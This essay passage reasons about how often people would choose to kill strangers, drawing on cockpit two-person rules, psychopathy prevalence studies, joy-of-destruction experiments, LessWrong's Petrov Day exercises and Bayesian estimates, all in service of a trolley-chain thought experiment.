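Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures. When a pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant would usually take their place in the cockpit. Many airlines elsewhere already did this.

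The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objected in *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016) that such measures had been introduced without a structured risk assessment and that the crash was an extremely rare event. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) found similar doubts among airlines, authorities, unions and crew. In a sample of 268 responses, weighted so that pilots would not dominate, 165 respondents said the measure wasn't effective and appropriate, and 81 said it was. Respondents worried most about security, and also about distraction and extra work for cabin crew. The agency warned that the survey might not represent the industry.

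In July 2016 EASA told airlines to assess the risks and decide for themselves. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Australia's regulator took the same approach. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), issued in May, again recommends two people in the cockpit at all times. According to the agency, airlines and countries with the rule haven't found new risks that outweigh the benefit. The recommendation isn't mandatory, and an airline can avoid it by showing that other measures are equally safe. The stated purpose is now mainly to guard against a pilot falling ill while alone in the cockpit, and EASA lists a 2024 Lufthansa incident among its reasons.

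The security objection deserves a closer look, because the rule brings another person into the cockpit who might also be dangerous. Let *p* be the chance that a pilot tries to crash the aircraft during a colleague's break, and *s* the chance that the attendant deters or stops them. Let *q* be the chance that the attendant tries to do so, and *t* the chance that the pilot stops the attendant. The rule makes the flight safer if

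*p* × *s* > *q* × (1 − *t*)

If pilots and attendants are equally likely to be dangerous, adding an attendant is worthwhile only if *s* and *t* add up to more than 1. For example, if attendants stop 40% of murderous pilots, pilots must stop more than 60% of murderous attendants. That seems likely enough, since the attendant has no seat at the controls and usually can't fly. European and American regulators knew of no incident that an attendant's presence in the cockpit had caused. Because such incidents would be rare anyway, this is some evidence that the practice is safe, but only weak evidence.

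The Germanwings co-pilot waited until he was alone to act, so the rule would have taken away his opportunity. An attendant in the cockpit might also have opened the door for the captain. The same is true of a LAM Mozambique Airlines flight in 2013, when a captain alone in the cockpit flew the plane into the ground in Namibia while somebody knocked on the door. The crash killed 33 people.

Other crashes on the BEA's list show that a second person in the cockpit can sometimes do little to stop a pilot. In 1982 a Japan Airlines captain with schizophrenia pushed the nose down at a height of 164 feet while the co-pilot pulled the other way, and 24 people died. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately crashed the aircraft, and the co-pilot in the next seat couldn't prevent it. In 1999 an EgyptAir captain got back into the cockpit and tried to pull the aircraft out of a dive while the relief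 co-pilot kept pushing it down. All 217 people on board died. Investigators never established the relief co-pilot's reasons. A flight attendant would have had even less chance than these trained pilots.

In a cockpit with two people, either pilot can still crash the aircraft without the other's agreement, though the second person can witness the attempt and may be able to stop it. If the second person succeeds with probability *s*, the risk falls from *p* to *p* × (1 − *s*). That is much higher than *p*², the risk if a crash required two independent malicious people, unless the second person nearly always succeeds.

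Two-person control of nuclear weapons comes closer to the formula. In an American missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. But this guards only against the people who carry out the order, and the president can give it alone.

### Already at the lever

A person in the standard chain can't add a second key, call a vote or find out who is next, and every later lever works the same way as theirs. Nobody should have so much power, but this person does, and they use it whether they pull the lever or pass.

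If six people at each lever must all agree, both those who minimise expected deaths and those who refuse to kill would pass. The two groups would then make the same choice, but that doesn't settle who was right about the original chain. Whoever built that chain may deserve most of the blame for what happens in it, whatever the first person chooses. But someone who has to choose before the rules change still needs to decide how large the risk of later murders is and whether such a risk can justify killing the captive.

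## How many people would do it, and what past restraint shows

Nearly every calculation so far has used a made-up malice rate, most often 1%. Forum users tend to choose 1% or 2% because they have read that roughly that share of people are sociopaths. One commenter, who thought the rate depended on the day, also guessed 1% in the message-board thread *What percentage of people would choose to exterminate humanity?*

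The exact rate hardly matters to the first person if they want to minimize expected deaths, since they would pull at any rate above about 1 in 17 billion. It matters much more to the 28th person, whose answer changes at 0.8%, and to anyone who thinks a small enough risk doesn't count.

### Psychopathy in the general population

"Sociopath" is mostly a popular word. Researchers usually measure psychopathy, a personality type marked by shallow emotions, a lack of remorse and often superficial charm. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies covering 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics, and estimated that 4.5% had psychopathy (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 7.9%). Rates in individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%.

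Much of this variation depends on who took part and how the researchers defined psychopathy. The usual standard is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which a trained rater scores 20 items using an interview and the person's records. A score of 30 out of 40 normally counts as psychopathy. The combined rate was 1.2% in studies that used this checklist or a version of it, and 5.4% in studies that used other methods, mostly self-report questionnaires. The rate was 1.9% in samples from the general community, 8.1% among university students and 12.9% among staff of certain organisations. When Sanz-García and colleagues analysed method and sample type together, only sample type remained statistically significant.

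In the next table, everyone with psychopathy counts as a malicious person who pulls at the first opportunity, and everyone else passes. The first assumption is certainly wrong.

| Estimate | Share of people | Chance of any death if the first person passes | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCL-R or a version of it | 1.2% | 33% | 142 million |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 47% | 180 million |
| All studies | 4.5% | 78% | 186 million |
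| Other methods | 5.4% | 84% | 167 million |

The expected deaths are similar in every row because they peak at a malice rate of about 3% and change slowly around the peak. The dispute over how to measure psychopathy therefore makes little difference to these estimates. Their problem is that they equate psychopathy with malice.

The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose work in the 1940s shaped the modern concept of psychopathy, distinguished psychopaths from criminals and thought that some psychopaths never commit a crime. Most killers are not psychopaths. Sanz-García and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which only 27.8% of homicide offenders scored 30 or more on the PCL-R.

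Suppose that one adult in a thousand is a homicide offender (an invented figure) and that 1.2% of all adults have psychopathy. The share of people with psychopathy who are homicide offenders is then

0.278 × 0.001 / 0.012

or about 2.3%. People with psychopathy would be roughly 30 times as likely as others to have killed somebody, but about 98% of them wouldn't have done so. Even this overstates how much the personality itself predicts, because the checklist was developed in prisons and gives points for juvenile delinquency, breaking parole and a varied criminal record.

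Most homicides are also a poor guide to who would pull the lever. A killer usually has a quarrel, a fear or something to gain, whereas the person at the lever gets nothing except the deaths. Someone without remorse may not care about the captives, but that isn't a reason to kill them. As with Hume's knaves, a purely selfish person who pulled the lever in 34th place would lose everything that other people provide.

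Psychopathy also appears to be a matter of degree, so its measured prevalence depends on where researchers draw the line. In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (2022), Sanz-García and colleagues gave a personality test to 682 people and applied six definitions, all of which gave low rates. No definition included a willingness to kill strangers, and nobody knows what fraction of people with psychopathy have that willingness. If one in a thousand did, they would add about 0.0012% to the malice rate, and passing would still lead to about 200,000 expected deaths.

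### Destroying other people's money

Experiments can test whether people will harm a stranger for no benefit, as long as the harm is small. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) introduced the joy-of-destruction game and ran it with 40 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. The students earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements. After each round, they could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings, at no cost or gain to themselves. Each student kept the same partner throughout.

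In the open version, students could see how much their partner had destroyed. In the hidden version, a random process also destroyed some of everyone's money, so victims usually couldn't tell how much of the loss their partner had caused. Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. In both versions, destruction rose sharply in the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate.

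Abbink and Sadrieh interpreted this as evidence that people enjoy being nasty. Students didn't destroy noticeably more when they had earned less than their partner probably had, which counts against envy as a motive. In the hidden version, the amount they destroyed was also unrelated to the losses they had seen in the previous round, whereas in the open version victims retaliated immediately. But Abbink and Sadrieh also considered *pre-emptive retaliation*, in which people destroy money because they expect their partner to do the same. Some of the apparently nasty students may therefore have been closer to preventive pullers than to malicious people. The figures are shares of decisions, so they don't mean that 39.4% of students were nasty.

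In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (2011), Klaus Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann had players decide just once whether to pay a little to reduce a stranger's earnings. About one in ten did so openly, and about a quarter did so when chance might have destroyed the money anyway. Fear of retaliation can't explain the difference, since nobody could retaliate in either version. People seem to find it easier to be nasty when they can hide it, perhaps even from themselves. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, which reports two meta-analyses of experiments like these, describes the field as smaller and more varied than research on kindness.

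These results count against the hope that people never hurt strangers without a reason. They don't provide an estimate of the malice rate, because a student who would burn 80 cents for fun may be horrified by the thought of killing anyone. Concealment could still matter in the chain. The standard rules don't specify whether anyone finds out who pulled, and a person who fears punishment has less to fear near the end, where pulling kills a large part of the population. A pull in 34th place would leave no one to punish the person who did it.

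### What people say about destroying the world

Surveys can cover much larger harms, but people risk nothing by answering. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux measured what they call a *need for chaos* in *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (2023). They asked people how much they agreed with a set of statements, including one that society should be burned to the ground and one about fantasising that a natural disaster wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. The researchers wanted to explain why some people share hostile rumours about politicians of every party. They argued that people who feel they have lost status may welcome disorder as a chance to gain some.

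In an early version of the work, about a quarter of respondents agreed that society should be burned to the ground. Many were probably using the strongest words available to express contempt for politics, since arson would presumably be much more common if a quarter of people meant this literally. A 2021 follow-up study by Arceneaux and colleagues found that some people with high scores seemed to want to rebuild society, while others appeared to enjoy destruction for its own sake. Only the second group resembles the malicious people in the chain, and their survey answers don't show that they would act destructively.

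Careless and joking answers are a bigger problem when the true rate is low. In 2024 the Pew Research Center reported that 12% of adults under 30 in one online opt-in survey had claimed to hold a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The real share is practically zero. Suppose that 4% of respondents will say yes to anything and one person in 10,000 truly wants to kill everyone. The survey would find that about 4.01% want to, and it would find 4% if nobody did. A larger sample doesn't help, because about 4% of its respondents would also say yes to anything.

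In *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres describes the kinds of people who might press a doomsday button if they had one. They include members of apocalyptic cults, extreme environmentalists who see humanity as a disease, some people who think that ending all suffering would justify ending all life, and mass shooters who have written that they want everybody dead. These examples make it hard to believe that the malice rate is exactly zero, but we can't estimate the rate from them because nobody knows how many similar people have never written anything down.

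Some of these people aren't cruel. In the informal online poll *Thought experiment given a button to terminate all humanity*, one commenter expected any sincere negative utilitarian to press the button. Negative utilitarians give priority to reducing suffering, and the extreme version of their view seems to recommend a painless end to all life. Another commenter voted against pressing the button but saw nothing wrong with pressing it, since nobody would be around to experience the loss.

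Someone who wants to end humanity, and has no interest in smaller massacres, would pass at every turn except the 34th, because killing fewer people would achieve nothing for them and would end the chain. If everyone else passed, the expected deaths from such people would be their share of the population times 8.6 billion. At a rate of one in a million, that is about 8,600 deaths, roughly half the figure for people who pull at the first opportunity.

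The closest recent survey question is about trust. YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* polled 1,112 American adults in May 2026 and had half of them imagine everyone in the world privately pressing a red or a blue button. If more than 50% press blue, everyone survives. If fewer than 50% do, only those who pressed red survive. Of those given the question, 64% chose blue and 19% chose red. Pressing red guarantees the presser's own survival, and nobody dies if everyone presses it, so a red vote is no sign of malice. A malicious person might press red in the hope that the blue voters lose, but the poll can't distinguish that person from a frightened one.

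### Petrov Day

A better test would give many people real power to destroy something that others value. The online forum LessWrong, whose members discuss rationality and risks to humanity, has tried this on a very small scale in an annual exercise commemorating Stanislav Petrov. Petrov was a Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He judged it a false alarm and reported it as one.

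Since 2019 the forum's staff have marked the date with a group exercise. In the early years, they emailed selected members personal codes, any one of which would take down the front page for a day. The arithmetic is similar to the chain's, since the page stays up only if everyone holds back.

| Year | Who could take a front page down | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 125 members with codes | It stayed up |
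| 2020 | 270 members with codes | One member took it down after a stranger deceived him |
| 2021 | 200 people with codes, on two sites | Both stayed up |
| 2022 | Logged-in members, beginning with the most established | It went down, after an earlier false start |
| 2024 | Ten volunteers playing generals | Nobody launched an attack |

Much of the apparent hostility in the first year was play. According to *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* (2019), 102 logged-in users clicked the big red button on the front page, and 18 of them then entered a code, though none of the 18 had received a real one. One typed eight zeros and another "diediedie". Some had created accounts that day, apparently for this purpose, with names such as "bomb_presser". Several entered codes before finding out what the button did, and a commenter admitted clicking it because it was big and shiny. Counting those clicks as attempts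 at destruction would have greatly inflated the estimated rate of malice.

None of the 125 people with real codes used them. One commenter found this surprising, since a few percent of people in polls will endorse almost anything, and 4% of 125 is five people. Another replied that the staff had chosen people they trusted. One recipient found the code in a spam folder after the deadline, so not all of the 125 had made a decision.

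In 2020 the page lasted less than a day. *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (2020) includes an explanation from Chris Leong, the member whose code took it down. At 11:26 that morning he received a private message from an account called "petrov_day_admin_account". The sender claimed that he belonged to a special group of 30 users, and that the site would go down unless at least five of them entered their codes within half an hour. He entered his about seven minutes later. He had also received the genuine instructions, and the button still had a warning that pressing it would take the site down.

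Leong had been asking other people whether to press the button and was open to arguments either way, so he wasn't firmly committed to holding back. He said he had considered it a game and hadn't known how seriously others took it. A staff member replied that he was very disappointed and didn't think "just a game" was a fair description. Leong later wrote a post about the episode, *On Destroying the World* (2020).

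In 2020, Leong thought he was keeping the site up, so he belongs with people who pull by mistake, and the result shouldn't be counted as one malicious person in 270. The sender wanted the page to go down but had to persuade somebody else to do it. One commenter pointed out that beyond the 270 people with direct access, the whole world had indirect access, so the number of people with codes is a poor guide to the number who might cause harm. This danger doesn't arise in the standard chain, where nobody can contact the person at the lever.

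The following year's exercise included the EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism. Trusted users of each site could take down the other (*Petrov Day Retrospective 2021*, 2021). Neither site went down, but *Petrov Day Retrospective* (Ruby, 2021) reported that only 70 of the 100 recipients on the EA Forum and 30 of the 100 on LessWrong had opened the email. At most about 100 people had therefore consciously held back.

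Ruby, who organised that year's event, also accepted that the exercise put heavy social pressure on people. The codes were personal, the staff would have published the name of anyone who used one, and using one could have damaged their job prospects in the community. A participant had already asked in *Clarifying the Petrov Day Exercise* that people be allowed to opt in. Other critics thought the ritual reversed Petrov's example, because he had resisted pressure to report an attack, whereas the members complied with pressure to leave a button alone.

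The 2022 exercise was anonymous. At first only members with a high reputation score could press the button, and the threshold fell during the day. A programming error also let users with a score of zero press it, and at least one did. After the staff fixed the error, someone took down the front page once the threshold had dropped below 300 points. According to Ruby's 2022 *Petrov Day Retrospective*, 335 members with at least 300 points were active on the site that day, and 271 of them visited the front page.

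In the 2022 exercise, names were no longer public and less established members also got the button, so either change could explain why the page went down after surviving when names were public (apart from the deception). This limits the comparison with the joy-of-destruction game. The result also doesn't show that established members are more trustworthy. One commenter argued that an established member could have waited until the threshold fell, to avoid suspicion or to keep the page up for longer. Another pointed out that much of the time reserved for established members was at night in Europe.

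Some people also had reasons to press the button that involved neither malice nor deception. Users of a prediction market had bet on whether the page would go down, and one would have been paid about $260 if it did. Another user said that he and a friend had fully intended to press the button, but that the false start had spoiled the fun.

The 2024 event was openly a game. *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* (Arnold and Pace, 2024) describes how ten volunteers played generals on two opposing sides, each able to launch an attack alone, while two others played officers in Petrov's position. An attack would have removed the front page only for the roughly 300 people who had opted in. The generals could talk to one another and promised to tell the other side if anybody launched. The closest call came when one officer asked the staff to report an attack if his missile count exceeded a certain number.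 Given how the game generated those counts, this had about a 40% chance of producing a false alarm, but the organisers skipped that hour because of a technical fault.

No participant in these exercises is known to have simply wanted to do harm. That is mildly reassuring, but they could cause only an inconvenience, and most were trusted members of a community devoted to preventing disasters. Someone who would happily take down a web page as a joke would almost certainly not kill a captive, and the exercises could miss a would-be mass murderer who saw no point in taking down a web page.

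### Learning from earlier passes

As in the earlier example, the 25th person should lower their estimate of the malice rate after 24 people pass. How much they should lower it depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose for now that malicious people always pull at the first opportunity and everybody else passes.

Someone with no idea of the malice rate might begin with a *uniform prior*, which treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. At a malice rate *p*, the chance of 24 passes in a row is (1 − *p*)^24, so each possible rate now gets a weight in proportion to that number. The average rate under these weights is

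∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^24 d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)^24 d*p*

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The top is 1/(25 × 26) and the bottom is 1/25, so the chance that the next person is malicious is 1 in 26, or about 3.8%. In general, after *n* passes it is 1/(*n* + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession.

A uniform prior is very pessimistic, since it gives the first stranger an even chance of being malicious. A more realistic choice is the Beta(1, 99) distribution, which has an average of 1% and is equivalent to a uniform prior after 98 earlier passes. Another 24 passes lower the chance that the next person is malicious from 1 in 100 to 1 in 124.

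Both figures are well above the 25th person's break-even rate of about 0.1%. To be exact, the 25th person also has to consider the other eight people still to come, and each further pass would make malice look a little rarer. Averaging over every possible rate gives these results:

| Belief before any passes | Chance the 26th person is malicious | Expected deaths if the 25th passes | Deaths if the 25th pulls |
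|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 26 | 408 million | 17 million |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1 in 124 | 124 million | 17 million |

To minimize expected deaths, the 25th person should still pull. Passing would become the better choice only after they had seen about 900 passes with the Beta(1, 99) prior, or about 1,000 with the uniform prior.

The chain is therefore too short for passes to change the decision much. If the malice rate is known to be 1%, someone who minimises expected deaths passes only from 29th place onward. If they start with a Beta(1, 99) prior and update it after each pass, they do so from 28th place. The first person, who has the most to gain from knowing the rate, has seen no passes.

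Even this modest reassurance depends on malicious people being impulsive. If 1% of people are malicious, the patient ones pass at every place before the 29th, so the 25th person learns nothing about them from the 24 earlier passes.

If a share *h* of malicious people are impulsive, the chance of 24 passes is (1 − *hp*)^24. If the malice rate *p* is 10% and one malicious person in ten is impulsive, that chance is 0.99^24, or about 79%. It is the same if 1% of people are malicious and all of them are impulsive. Someone at the lever who knew only about the passes couldn't distinguish these two chains, though the first contains ten times as many malicious people.

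### Disasters that leave no witnesses

Humanity has survived decades with terrible weapons, but this may be weaker evidence than some people think that those who want to destroy humanity are extremely rare or powerless. Nobody can find a disaster in their own past that would have prevented them from existing, as Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Records of asteroid impacts, for example, may therefore make the worst impacts look rarer than they are.

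Suppose that a disaster happens with probability *P* and that observers survive it with probability *Q*. Among the histories that still have observers, the share with a disaster in the past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this is about 9%, so survivors who took their own past as a typical sample would put the chance of disaster at 9% when it was really 50%. If nobody survives such a disaster, no observer will find one in the record, however likely it was.

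The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this doesn't make the historical record a biased guide to the risk. To see why, suppose you thought it equally likely that the last century had carried a 1% or a 50% risk of extinction. People were much more likely to survive if the risk was 1%, so finding yourself alive should lower the probability you give the higher risk from 50% to about 34%. The absence of a disaster is then ordinary evidence that the risk was low.

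In the doubling chain, getting a turn is evidence about how often people pull. A person in 25th place always finds that 24 people have passed, but that person might never have had a turn. If someone earlier had pulled, the 25th person would probably be alive at home. So a defender of the shadow has only a weak case here for saying that survival teaches nothing because nobody could have observed anything else. That case is harder to assess when a disaster would have left nobody at all, because philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence can count as evidence.

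The disagreement matters for only a small part of the chain. If a world had run the chain many times, the survivors would know about nearly all the killings, since even a pull by the 33rd person would leave about half of humanity alive. At a malice rate of 1%, with impulsive killers, more than 60% of killings would have at most 524,288 victims, so people could estimate the rate from these smaller massacres. But people who want nothing less than the end of humanity would commit no smaller massacres. They would pass in 33 of the 34 positions, and the only pull that revealed them would leave one survivor.

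### How many passes would be enough

The *rule of three* shows how much restraint somebody would have to observe before calling malice rare enough. After *n* passes and no pulls, look for the malice rate at which so long a run of passes would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians treat 3/*n* as an upper limit with 95% confidence. The true rate may be far below it, but a higher rate would have produced an unbroken run less than one time in twenty.

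| Passes in a row | Upper limit on the malice rate |
|---|---|
| 24 | 12% |
| 125, the number of codes in 2019 | 2.4% |
| 271, the established members who saw the front page in 2022 | 1.1% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million |
| 8.6 billion | 1 in 2.9 billion |
| 51 billion | 1 in 17 billion |

The Petrov Day rows concern people who would take down a web page, and they are based on the generous assumption that everyone counted knew about their power and could have used it. Even so, the limits are more than a hundred million times too high to reassure the first person in the chain.

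Bringing the limit down to the first person's break-even rate would require observing about 51 billion passes without a single pull, which means everyone on Earth would have to face the lever about six times. A pass would count only if a malicious person in the same position would have pulled, so passes by murderers waiting for a longer track would not count.

Later people need far less evidence. The 30th person's break-even rate is 3.6%, so they would need to have seen 82 passes, but they have seen 29. The 31st would need about 36 and has seen 30. The 32nd needs 15 and has seen 31, making them the first to have seen enough, but by then there are 2.1 billion people on the track.
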